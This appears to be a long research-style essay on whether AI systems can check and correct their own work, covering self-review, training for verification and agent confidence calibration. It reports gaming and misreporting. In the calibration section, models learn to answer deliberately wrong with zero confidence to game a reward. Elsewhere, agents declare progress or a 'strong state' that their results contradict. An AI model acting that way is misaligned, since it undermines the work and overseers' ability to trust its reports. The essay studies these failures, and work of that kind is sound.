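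A perfect verifier makes the retention rate 1, so any repair rate above zero eventually brings accuracy to 100 percent. Yang and colleagues found this when they gave Llama 3 8B an oracle. The model doesn't need to be good at repair, since on four-option questions it could reach 100 percent by guessing.

A model that is told its answer is wrong still needs to try something new. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, told five models whether each of their answers to a four-option maths test was right. The models kept 97 to 99.9 percent of their right answers, but corrected only 17 to 41 percent of the answers they were told were wrong. Guessing among the three remaining options would have corrected 33 percent, so Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, both at about 17 percent, did much worse than chance. Tao and colleagues suggest that telling a model only whether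 its answer is right often isn't enough to overcome a confident wrong answer.

### Why real curves flatten sooner

Yang and colleagues tested their formula over five rounds of review, using eight models and eight benchmarks. They calculated each curve from the first review and compared it with the model's later scores. They report a close match, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it.

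The support is weaker than "eight models and eight benchmarks" suggests. The paper tests only some of the 64 possible pairings, including all eight models on BoolQ and one model, GLM-4 9B, on all eight benchmarks. It shows the match in plots but doesn't quantify the error. Some of these curves would also be easy to fit. For DeepSeek 7B on BoolQ, the 2024 rates imply a fall of only about 0.9 points over five rounds, so a flat line would fit almost as well.

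The formula assumes that both rates stay constant, which Yang and colleagues checked for only one model, Llama 3 8B. The repair rate probably falls, because the first review fixes the mistakes that are easy to fix and leaves a harder set for the second. Even on a single question, a model is more prone to some wrong answers than others, and those are more likely to survive review.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. It can fix 20 of its 40 mistakes, each with a 50 percent chance per review, and will never fix the other 20. The first review fixes 10 of the 40 on average, so the measured repair rate is 25 percent. The table compares what the formula predicts from that rate with what would actually happen.

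| Reviews | Predicted score | Actual score | Actual repair rate in that review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | – |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 25% |
| 2 | 77.5 | 75 | 17% |
| 3 | 83.1 | 77.5 | 10% |
| 4 | 87.3 | 78.8 | 6% |
| 5 | 90.5 | 79.4 | 3% |
| Limit | 100 | 80 | 0% |

The two columns are identical after one review and differ by only 2.5 points after two, a gap that would be hard to detect with a 100-question test. But as the reviews continue, one column approaches 100 percent and the other approaches 80 percent.

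Retention can change in the same way. The right answers that survive a first review are probably the ones the model is least likely to change, so later reviews turn fewer of them wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 would then switch answers less often on the multiple-choice questions than the calculation suggests, and its final score could be above or below 34 percent.

The test with six different starting accuracies doesn't settle whether the rates are the same for every question. If each question had its own rates, accuracy on each would still approach its own limit, and the average of those limits wouldn't depend on the starting accuracy either. The starting accuracy would affect the limit only for questions on which the model never changes its answer.

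Such questions may be common in the SAT example. Stav and colleagues set the models' sampling temperature to 0, so each model gives nearly the same output whenever it gets the same input. If a review leaves a wrong answer unchanged, the next review starts from the same text and will probably leave it unchanged too. The projected 98 percent therefore depends on the 15 problems still wrong after the review being about as repairable as the first 57, and they probably aren't.

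### Evidence from repeated attempts

The repair rate fell over successive attempts in *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026), which tracked agents over five attempts at image tasks. It counted a task as solved once any attempt had succeeded, so a later failure could not undo an earlier success. Cumulative success was about 62 percent after the first attempt, 70 after the second, 75 after the third and 79 after the fifth. The second attempt solved 21 percent of the remaining tasks, the third 17 percent, and the next two about 8 percent each. At a constant 21 percent, success after five attempts would have been 85 percent.

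Programming tasks fall roughly into two groups, those where models can repair their failed programs and those where they mostly can't. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (ICML 2026) gave GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to ten attempts to repair their own failed programs, with feedback. The models first wrote several programs for each task, and a failed program was 36 times more likely to be repaired if at least one of the others had passed. Just over half of the total gain came from the first repair. In 38 percent of the cases that were never repaired, the model produced the same wrong program all ten times, and this rose to 49 percent when it could see its full history of attempts. Showing the history didn't raise the repair rate, and on the hardest benchmark it lowered it by 7.5 points.

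The groups seem to differ in the kind of mistake involved. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly, while logic errors persisted. Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" mistakes, and reports that DeepSeek-Chat repaired about 20 percent of its errors in the first round and hardly any after that. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku continued to make repairs and had fixed 68 and 61 percent of their errors by the third round. If their single-review repair rates of 27 and 29 percent had stayed constant and no repair had been undone, they would have reached similar totals of 61 and 64 percent. So the constant-rate formula isn't always too optimistic. It may work best for models whose mistakes are mostly arithmetic slips.

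Mixed difficulty can also make predictions inaccurate when the steps differ. Reitich studied a chain in which one model solved a maths problem, solved it again after reading a second model's solution, and passed its answer to a third model to check and fix. Predictions using rates averaged over all problem types overestimated final accuracy by 12 points on pairs of linear equations and by 11 on the most deeply nested arithmetic, but underestimated it on easier arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type reduced the 12-point error to 2 points and the 11-point error to 6.

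Most direct measurements of repeated self-review show an early plateau. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) followed models through five rounds and rarely saw a clear rise after the first or second, after which accuracy usually moved up and down slightly. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), scores typically settled after one round on multiple-choice tasks and took longer on tasks that required the model to write text. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) applied up to three rounds of correction to two newer models. When each revision replaced the previous answer, Qwen3-4B kept improving, but Qwen3-8B peaked at the second round and then slipped a little. Accuracy can't rise and then fall if the rates of keeping correct answers and repairing wrong ones are constant and the first is higher, though a decline this small could be noise.

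### A stable level of error

Tao and colleagues also found almost no gain after the first revision, in runs of up to five passes. They argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by rereading its own output, because it gets no new information. That is too strong as a general rule, because a review can sometimes use information in the question that the first answer missed. In the same study, people revised their own answers to the same maths test with no outside help, and their average accuracy rose from 83 to 88 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5's SAT results also improved with no outside information.

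Once a review has caught what it can, the remaining errors are mostly ones that the same kind of review misses. Even without external correction, repeated self-review of a fixed set of answers doesn't have to make accuracy fall indefinitely, because any repair rate above zero can offset some correct answers that the review spoils. In the opening example, each review keeps 95 percent of the charity's good notes good and repairs 20 percent of the bad ones, so the share of good notes levels off at 80 percent. But an agent would also see a level score if it had stopped finding its mistakes, so it can't take the plateau as a sign that its work is correct.

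## What training adds to self-checking

The level at which repeated review settles depends on the retention and repair rates, and training can change both. Since late 2024, developers have released *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. As these models reason, they often recheck a step or drop an approach that isn't working. An agent built on such a model has the same tendency in every run, including runs without external correction.

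### Where the habit comes from

The usual method is reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, describe a standard version. The model answers the same maths question eight times. A program compares each final answer with the true one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the group:

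advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. If two of the eight attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

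If attempts in which the model writes "wait" and redoes a step reach the true answer more often, this procedure makes such passages more common, even though it doesn't require the model to check its work. But the model has to try them first. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, trained very small models to multiply, with the option of checking each step. Reinforcement learning made one of them check far more often, but only when its practice attempts were more random.

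A reasoning model's ability to correct itself during a run comes from external correction in training, where an answer key determined every reward. That ability helps the charity only if it works on the kinds of mistakes that come up that week.

Checking is a by-product of this procedure. SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to train self-correction directly. The model answers a question twice, with no feedback in between, and reinforcement learning rewards it for the second answer. The model therefore practises correcting mistakes it has just made.

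### What happens after the first answer

A reasoning model often reaches an answer and then keeps thinking. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much that extra thinking achieves. They collected 3,427 chains of reasoning from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, and used another model to mark every place where a candidate answer appeared. Human raters agreed with 94 percent of a sample of these marks. The researchers called the text between consecutive candidate answers a reflection.

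Over 90 percent of reflections kept the same answer or switched to another correct one. Usually fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong answer. Reflections made up 17 to 48 percent of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Those shares understate how useful reflection is, because most first answers were already right and left nothing to correct. Kang and colleagues also ran one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a detector that stopped it at its first answer. The last column here is calculated from their scores.

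| Test | Stopped at first answer | Full reasoning | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 94.4 | 97.4 | 54% |
| AMC | 90.0 | 93.0 | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 82.1 | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0 | 70.8 | 17% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9 | 80.2 | 14% |

The detector may sometimes have stopped the model too early, which would exaggerate these gains. Even so, reflection helped on every test, whereas GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 lost accuracy when they reviewed their answers. Reflection removed the largest share of errors on MATH500, the easiest set, and much smaller shares on the competition problems.

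Reinforcement learning seems to work mostly by improving first answers. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after it. First answers improved by 7.7 points in one model and 4.6 in the other, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3. They also fine-tuned two models, varying how many of the training examples showed a reflection fixing a wrong answer. Whether none or all of the examples did, the chance that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one stayed between 3.6 and 5.9 percent.

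This method counts an answer as a correct first try even if the model made a mistake and fixed it before reaching that answer. Some of the improvement in first answers could therefore come from better checking of intermediate steps. The finding that later reflection seldom overturns an answer is solid, but it doesn't show that models rarely correct themselves while they work.

### Training the check instead of the answer

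In their self-verification study, Chen and colleagues agree that training a model to answer questions doesn't reliably make it better at judging answers. They then train the model to judge answers instead. The model answers questions, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training rewards the model only for predicting those marks. Each batch has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the model can't score well by always approving.

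The table compares the two kinds of training on three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The judging scores are for solutions that another model wrote, and the solving scores are averages over six maths tests.

| Model size | Judging, before | Judging, trained to answer | Judging, trained to check | Solving, trained to answer | Solving, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
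| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Models trained only to check solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and with shorter reasoning. The largest used about a quarter as much text. The result of *First Try Matters* therefore seems to reflect what developers reward more than a limit on what models can do. Chen and colleagues' claim of a lasting gap between solving and checking is weaker for the largest model, whose checking improved almost as much from training to solve as from training to check. All three models are small by 2026 standards, so the gap may be different or absent in larger ones.

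The labels still come from an answer key. Chen and colleagues also drop every question the model got wrong on every attempt, because it can learn little from them. The model therefore gets no practice at recognizing failure on problems it can't solve, where an agent working alone would most need the skill.

### Planted mistakes and natural ones

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a much higher recovery rate. They planted an error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Three of their models were smaller ones trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K problems, these three rarely corrected the error in writing, and their reasoning usually reached a wrong result, but the final answer they gave immediately afterwards was right in 55 to 78 percent of cases.

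Some recoveries still occurred when Phan and colleagues hid the question and left only the faulty reasoning, so the models probably weren't always ignoring their reasoning and solving the problem again. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the recoveries from ordinary runs. Strengthening it made models about 5 points better at finding errors on one benchmark, and weakening it made them worse. These models evidently have some ability to detect errors that doesn't appear in what they write.

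The models rarely corrected their own mistakes. On unaltered GSM8K problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning reached a wrong result in 17.5 percent of runs, and only about one in nine of those runs ended with the right answer. The other models recovered even less often. Models tend to make their own mistakes on problems where they are weak, whereas planted mistakes are usually in problems they could have solved.

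An attempt to teach correction with little compute also failed because of that difference. If models have a blind spot for their own errors because their training data contains few corrections, adding corrections should help. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. In a fifth of the worked solutions, they replaced each of one to four correct steps with a wrong step, the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. The models learned to produce those words and the right step, but not the error.

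The trained models became good at catching planted errors but stayed poor at catching natural ones, which came from a twin model trained on clean solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen 2.5 recognized 94 percent of the planted errors and 8 percent of the natural ones. For Gemma 3 on multiplication, the figures were 83 percent and 20 percent.

Wu and colleagues found that neither the difficulty of checking nor the choice of planted errors fully explained the failure. Checking a multiplication may be as hard as doing it, but the method also failed on Sudoku, where checking a move is easy. When they drew 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 natural multiplication errors, at least 95 percent of the natural errors appeared exactly among the planted ones.

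The planted errors appeared at random places, where the model would normally have written something else, so it could learn to notice steps it was unlikely to write. That cue is missing from its own mistakes, which are steps it is likely to write. This would also explain why a model that announced a mistake but failed to fix it usually wrote the same wrong step again.

SCoRe had found the same mismatch when training on corrections collected in advance, which is a reason to let the model practise on its own new mistakes. Wu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning succeeds because it does this, though they didn't train a model that way for comparison.

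### How good a checker has to be

A checker that misses many errors can still be useful. Yu and colleagues proved this for a simplified task with n steps, in which one wrong step ruins the result. The model proposes a step and then accepts or rejects it. If it rejects the step, it tries again from the same place until it accepts one.

Three numbers describe the model. The first is μ, the chance that a proposed step is right. The false-rejection rate is the chance that the model rejects a right step, and the false-acceptance rate is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Suppose all three lie strictly between 0 and 1. Then checking gives at least the accuracy of not checking if and only if

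false-rejection rate + false-acceptance rate ≤ 1

and the two accuracies are equal only when the sum is exactly 1. Tossing a coin over each step gives a sum of 1 and changes nothing. Anything better than a coin helps.

On each attempt, the model proposes and accepts a right step with probability μ × (1 − false-rejection rate), and a wrong step with probability (1 − μ) × false-acceptance rate. The chance that an accepted step is right is the first probability divided by the sum of the two.

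In Yu and colleagues' example, a model gets each step right with probability μ = 0.8. Its self-check rejects 30 percent of right steps and accepts 20 percent of wrong ones. The probability that an attempt is right and accepted is 0.56, and the probability that it is wrong and accepted is 0.04, so 93.3 percent of accepted steps are right. Over ten steps, the chance of a fully correct result is 50 percent, compared with 11 percent without checking. Because rejected steps are retried, this takes about 17 attempts instead of 10.

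This result seems to contradict the experiments in which self-review did harm. In Samanta and colleagues' study, the models' two error rates add up to about 0.65, well under 1, yet the loop spoiled more answers than it fixed. The theorem assumes that retries are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real retries aren't. A model may repeat its wrong step, as Wu and colleagues saw, or lose a right answer that it can't easily find again.

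Yu and colleagues also worked out a guarantee for the case where each rejection makes the next attempt less promising. It is much stricter. In the example above, it would require a false-rejection rate below 16 percent, where the simple theorem would allow up to 80. (Checking might still help above 16 percent, but the guarantee no longer covers it.)

Longer runs need an even better checker. If each step has a 93.3 percent chance of being right, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about one in a thousand. For an even chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, the checker in the example could miss only 0.2 percent of wrong steps, instead of 20 percent.

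Going back to earlier steps can keep an agent fairly accurate on tasks of any length, even with an imperfect checker and no outside help. In a second version of the procedure, the model returns to the previous step after a fixed number of rejections in one place. Suppose it gets four attempts at each step and, once it has gone wrong, rejects 80 percent of the steps it proposes next. By the paper's formulas, accuracy is then about 77 percent over ten steps and levels off near 76 percent as the task gets longer.

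Going back to fix mistakes relies on their becoming apparent later. That tends to happen in Sudoku, where a wrong number soon clashes with another, and going back helped Yu and colleagues' models there. It didn't help them in multiplication, where a wrong subtotal looks like any other number. The charity's 5 is more like a wrong subtotal than a wrong number in Sudoku.

Reinforcement learning also made these small models reject fewer correct steps but accept more wrong ones, which is unhelpful for long runs. Retries used up a limited budget during training, so training rewarded leniency.

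### Proofs millions of lines long

The strongest evidence that AI can reason correctly at great length comes from mathematics. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, in about 17 million lines of Lean code. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance of a flawless proof would be about one in 24 million.

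Both people and programs did the checks that certified the proof. 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists four tests by the developers of Lean and of Mathlib, its main library. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib, where experts had already reviewed it. Dozens of researchers compiled the code independently. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves the standard theorem, and several independently written checkers then checked the logic.

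According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge also guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. These accounts don't show how many of its own mistakes Claude caught before a program or a person did.

In the theorem's terms, Lean is a checker with a false-acceptance rate close to zero. A model that is often wrong can use it to build an argument of any length, provided that the model eventually finds each step. Finding the steps takes great ability, because the model must come up with the ideas itself, but this is different from the ability to stay accurate without correction.

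A better test is work that no proof checker has covered. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. That proof came with Lean code (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026), but more than half of the papers had none. By mid-November, three of the papers without Lean code had been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

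Three errors out of roughly 400 is a minimum. Aaronson wrote just after the release that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. If most of the remaining papers survive scrutiny, they will be evidence of long, correct reasoning without a proof checker's approval. They still wouldn't show what feedback the model had while it worked, or how many failed papers OpenAI left out.

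Lean also can't check whether a proof answers the intended question. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that omits the condition excluding zero. It is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. Among 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code for around 38 didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI hadn't said that it did. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one.

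### Outside mathematics

Nearly all the evidence on trained self-checking comes from maths and puzzles, so how far it extends to tasks without clear tests is uncertain. Even within maths, the gains from training transferred poorly in two studies. Reinforcement learning improved Yu and colleagues' models on multiplication of the size they had practised, up to eight digits, but made little difference at nine and ten. The models that learned to catch planted errors couldn't transfer the skill to natural errors in the same task. Both studies used very small models, and large ones generalize better, so similar failures in large models are possible but can't be assumed.

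Some self-checking habits from training probably carry over. A model that has learned to redo its arithmetic can do so as easily in a charity's report as in an exam. Judging whether a study's comparison group was fair is different, because no program could have graded that judgement thousands of times in training, and nothing in the agent's notes will contradict it if it is wrong.

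## Whether an agent's confidence stays honest over a long task

An agent that misses some of its mistakes can still be useful if it can estimate roughly how many it misses. Good calibration could partly make up for poor self-correction if the agent's confidence stays accurate as the run goes on.

### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose the charity's agent makes ten claims. It gives 90 percent confidence to five of them, and three of those are true. It gives 70 percent to the other five, and all of those are false.

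*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups forecasts with similar confidence and measures the gap between the average confidence and the share that came true in each group. It then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here the gaps are 30 points (90 against 60) and 70 points (70 against 0), so the ECE is 0.50.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each forecast and what happened, counting true as 1 and false as 0:

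Brier score = (3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 5 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.41

For both measures, lower is better and 0 is perfect.

*AUROC* measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Three true claims and seven false ones make 21 pairs. The true claim has higher confidence in 15 of them and ties in 6, so the AUROC is (15 + 3) ÷ 21, or 0.86. Guessing would give 0.5.

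The table compares the agent's forecasts with two alternatives for the same ten claims.

| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five claims, 70% for five | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| 60% for the same five, 0% for the others | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 30% for every claim | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

The agent ranks its claims well but is badly calibrated: its average confidence is 80 percent, but only 30 percent of the claims are true. Changing its 90 percent confidence levels to 60 percent and its 70 percent levels to 0 would fix the calibration without changing the ranking. Giving every claim 30 percent would also be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which claims to recheck, so a low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't by itself show that the confidence levels are useful for that.

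### Confidence during a long search

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) follows agents' confidence through long research tasks. The researchers tested five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on Humanity's Last Exam and on English and Chinese sets of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The agents could search Google and open web pages, up to 80 times per run, and made eight attempts at each question. At every step they stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also computed signals, such as entropy, from the probabilities the models gave to their words. Entropy is high when many next words seem likely.

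Halfway through a run, none of these signals had an average AUROC above 0.60, and combining them didn't help. At 90 percent of the way through, all of them were still below 0.70. At the end, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85. The agents were fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones once they had an answer, but poor at predicting whether they would find one.

The agents' confidence was also too high throughout. At the halfway point it averaged 77 percent, but only 31 percent of runs succeeded, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.46. At the end it still averaged 65 percent, with an ECE of 0.34.

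Part of the halfway gap may come from the wording of the question. The main prompt asked how likely the current step was to find useful information, and an agent can be 77 percent sure of that while rightly expecting to fail overall. When Li and colleagues instead asked one of the models about the final answer, in two ways, the AUROC still stayed low until late in the run. The finding about ranking therefore doesn't seem to depend on the wording, but the 77 percent is weak evidence of overconfidence about the outcome.

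The proposed explanation for the late jump is *path switching*, in which an agent gives up one line of search and starts another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence was 70 and then 65 percent while it focused on the ambassador clue, 60 percent when it switched to the Nobel clue, and 55 percent when it combined the two, which led it to the right man. Its confidence was lowest just before it found the answer because the earlier figures were about searches it later abandoned.

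Agents often switched approaches. On the English search questions, 87 percent of runs contained a phrase such as "let me try a different approach", and the average run had 8.5 of them. For one model on those questions, AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.57 just before the last switch and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it, across easy, medium and hard questions. But steps after the last switch are nearer the end of the run, when the agent has collected more evidence, so this comparison can't show that settling on a path makes confidence informative. An agent also can't know when it switches whether that switch will be its last.

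Results from coding tasks provide some support for this explanation. Agents working at a command line switched less, probably because their commands change files and are hard to undo. Their halfway AUROC was also higher, at 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. However, a command line also returns error messages, which may instead explain why their confidence was more informative.

### Restarting instead of interrupting

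Some methods use an agent's low confidence as a signal to reconsider its work. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the agent pause and rethink its next action whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Another method, BrowseConf, lets the agent finish. If its final confidence is below 90 percent, it starts the task again with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. Li and colleagues tested both methods with two models on all three benchmarks, and restarting was more accurate every time for a similar number of steps.

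The quality of the alarm probably explains much of this. Halfway through a run, an alarm set at 90 percent caught 96 percent of the failures, but only 64 percent of the runs it flagged went on to fail, barely above the failure rate for all runs. At the end, the same alarm caught 76 percent of the failures, and 88 percent of the runs it flagged had failed. An early alarm also interrupts an agent that may be about to change direction anyway.

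These agents could check their answers against the web, where any search could return a page that confirmed or contradicted them. In the headmaster run, confidence rose from 55 to 85 percent after a search turned up a promising name. An agent without web access might therefore do worse than the AUROC of 0.85 measured here.

Even so, the agents didn't use all the information in their own transcripts. When a different model monitored one agent's runs for patterns such as repeated failed searches, its AUROC at the halfway point was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. The monitor had no access to later steps or an answer key.

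### Judging finished work without running it

Coding agents provide a test with less outside evidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three leading models of early 2026 attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which involve changing several files in real software. A fresh copy of each model then reviewed that model's patches (proposed code changes) and estimated the chance that each was correct. It could read the code but not run it. In a separate condition, a copy made its forecast before any work began, from the task description and the original code.

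| Model | Patches that were correct | Average forecast after review | AUROC after review | AUROC before work began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Here the question was about the outcome, so the overconfidence is clear. The ranking was also close to chance. Seeing the patch didn't improve the ranking and may have made it slightly worse, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, the reviewer raised the forecast from 45 to 82 percent after seeing a patch that turned out to be wrong.

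Agents may judge their work much better when they can gather evidence about it, which would explain the gap between these AUROCs and the 0.85 for web research. But the models and tasks also differed, so these differences could account for some or all of it.

Growing doubt during a run wasn't a useful sign of failure either. Claude's average forecast fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 37 percent at the halfway point and 17 percent at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. But across the three models, average confidence differed by no more than 5 points between runs that would succeed and runs that would fail. Confidence seems to have fallen as runs went on, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

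Access to evidence also helps only if the agent looks at it. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent on a machine-learning project that wrote, more than 7,000 messages into the run, "Pipeline is in strong state". Its average score was then about 17, while the baseline it was trying to beat scored 3,395. It made this and similar optimistic statements after changing code or starting a job, without first comparing its results with the baseline.

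Agents can also miss visible evidence that a task is going wrong. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models household tasks in a simulator that sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier work. The simulator gave no error message, but the problem was usually visible in the next image. The models often reported progress when nothing had changed and failed to notice when finished work was undone. Their forecasts of the final outcome improved as the task went on, but they increasingly overestimated how much they had done so far.

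### From single steps to a whole run

An agent's confidence in each step can be perfectly calibrated and still be a poor guide to whether the whole run will succeed. Suppose an agent is 90 percent confident in each of ten steps, and 90 percent of its steps are right. About 35 percent of runs will have no mistakes if mistakes are independent, compared with 90 percent if all the mistakes fall in the same tenth of runs. The expected calibration error for single steps is zero in both cases. Some runs also succeed despite a wrong step, and others fail because sensible steps lead to the wrong goal.

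*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* therefore reduces the step confidences in a run to one number, either the last, the average, or the lowest, and compares it with whether the run succeeded. Using the lowest assumes that a run is only as reliable as its weakest step. The table gives results for an ordinary agent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

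| Confidence used for the run | ALFWorld ECE | ALFWorld AUROC | WebShop ECE | WebShop AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Average of all steps | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Lowest step | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

Confidence at the last step ranks runs best by a wide margin, as in web research. The lowest confidence across steps ranks them worst but has a slightly better ECE, presumably because a lower number offsets some of the overconfidence.

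Calibration improved when the agent wrote down its confidence and reasons for doubt at every step and kept them in its context. On ALFWorld, this cut the expected calibration error at the last step from 0.31 to 0.11. Adding pauses to rethink raised the success rate there from 66 to 74 percent. But rethinking often raised confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones. Successful runs often started with high confidence, which left less room for it to rise, but Zhang and colleagues also observed agents becoming surer of a mistaken plan.

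Another approach leaves the agent alone and trains a separate program to judge its runs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, computed 48 features from the probabilities a model gave to its own words during a run. They include how these probabilities change between steps, how much they vary within a step, their values at the first and last steps, and the number of steps. A simple formula turns the features into a confidence:

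confidence = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of features, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The program fits w and b using runs with known outcomes.

On Humanity's Last Exam, agents' stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.61. The trained program had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.64, so nearly all of the improvement was in the overall level of confidence. Its ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones improved more on GPQA, where AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.71.

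Zhang, Xiong and Wu also trained a version of the program on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. It ranked runs as well as the version trained on that exam, with an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.64, but its ECE was 0.50 instead of 0.03. The researchers attribute the failure to differences between multiple-choice and open-ended reasoning. Another probable cause is that agents get far fewer questions right on Humanity's Last Exam, so a confidence level learned on the easier test is much too high.

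### Training a model to state its confidence

The models themselves can also learn calibration from outcomes. The usual reward for reasoning models depends only on whether the answer is right, so it encourages confident guesses as much as well-founded answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that this reward doesn't produce calibration, so developers have to train for it separately.

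Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. That expected reward is p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so honesty about confidence doesn't reduce accuracy.

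Small changes to this formula can reward the model for being wrong on purpose. If the reward is the Brier penalty alone, the model can get the highest possible reward, zero, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. If the penalty counts double, an answer with probability p of being correct, given with honest confidence, earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero.

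Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models do learn this. A model with 3 billion parameters got almost every question wrong when trained on the Brier penalty alone. Compared with ordinary training, the double penalty lowered its accuracy on one set of reading questions from 63 to 53 percent for easy questions and from 21 to 10 percent for hard ones. Some models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The gaming isn't inevitable, since the double penalty did almost no harm on one maths set, though it destroyed accuracy on another. Accuracy stayed close to normal with Damani and colleagues' formula. The danger for an agent is that it could learn to give up on hard tasks and still have excellent calibration.

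Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied documents, then tested it on six other datasets to see whether its trained calibration held on new tasks.

| Training | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets | AUROC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
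| With the Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

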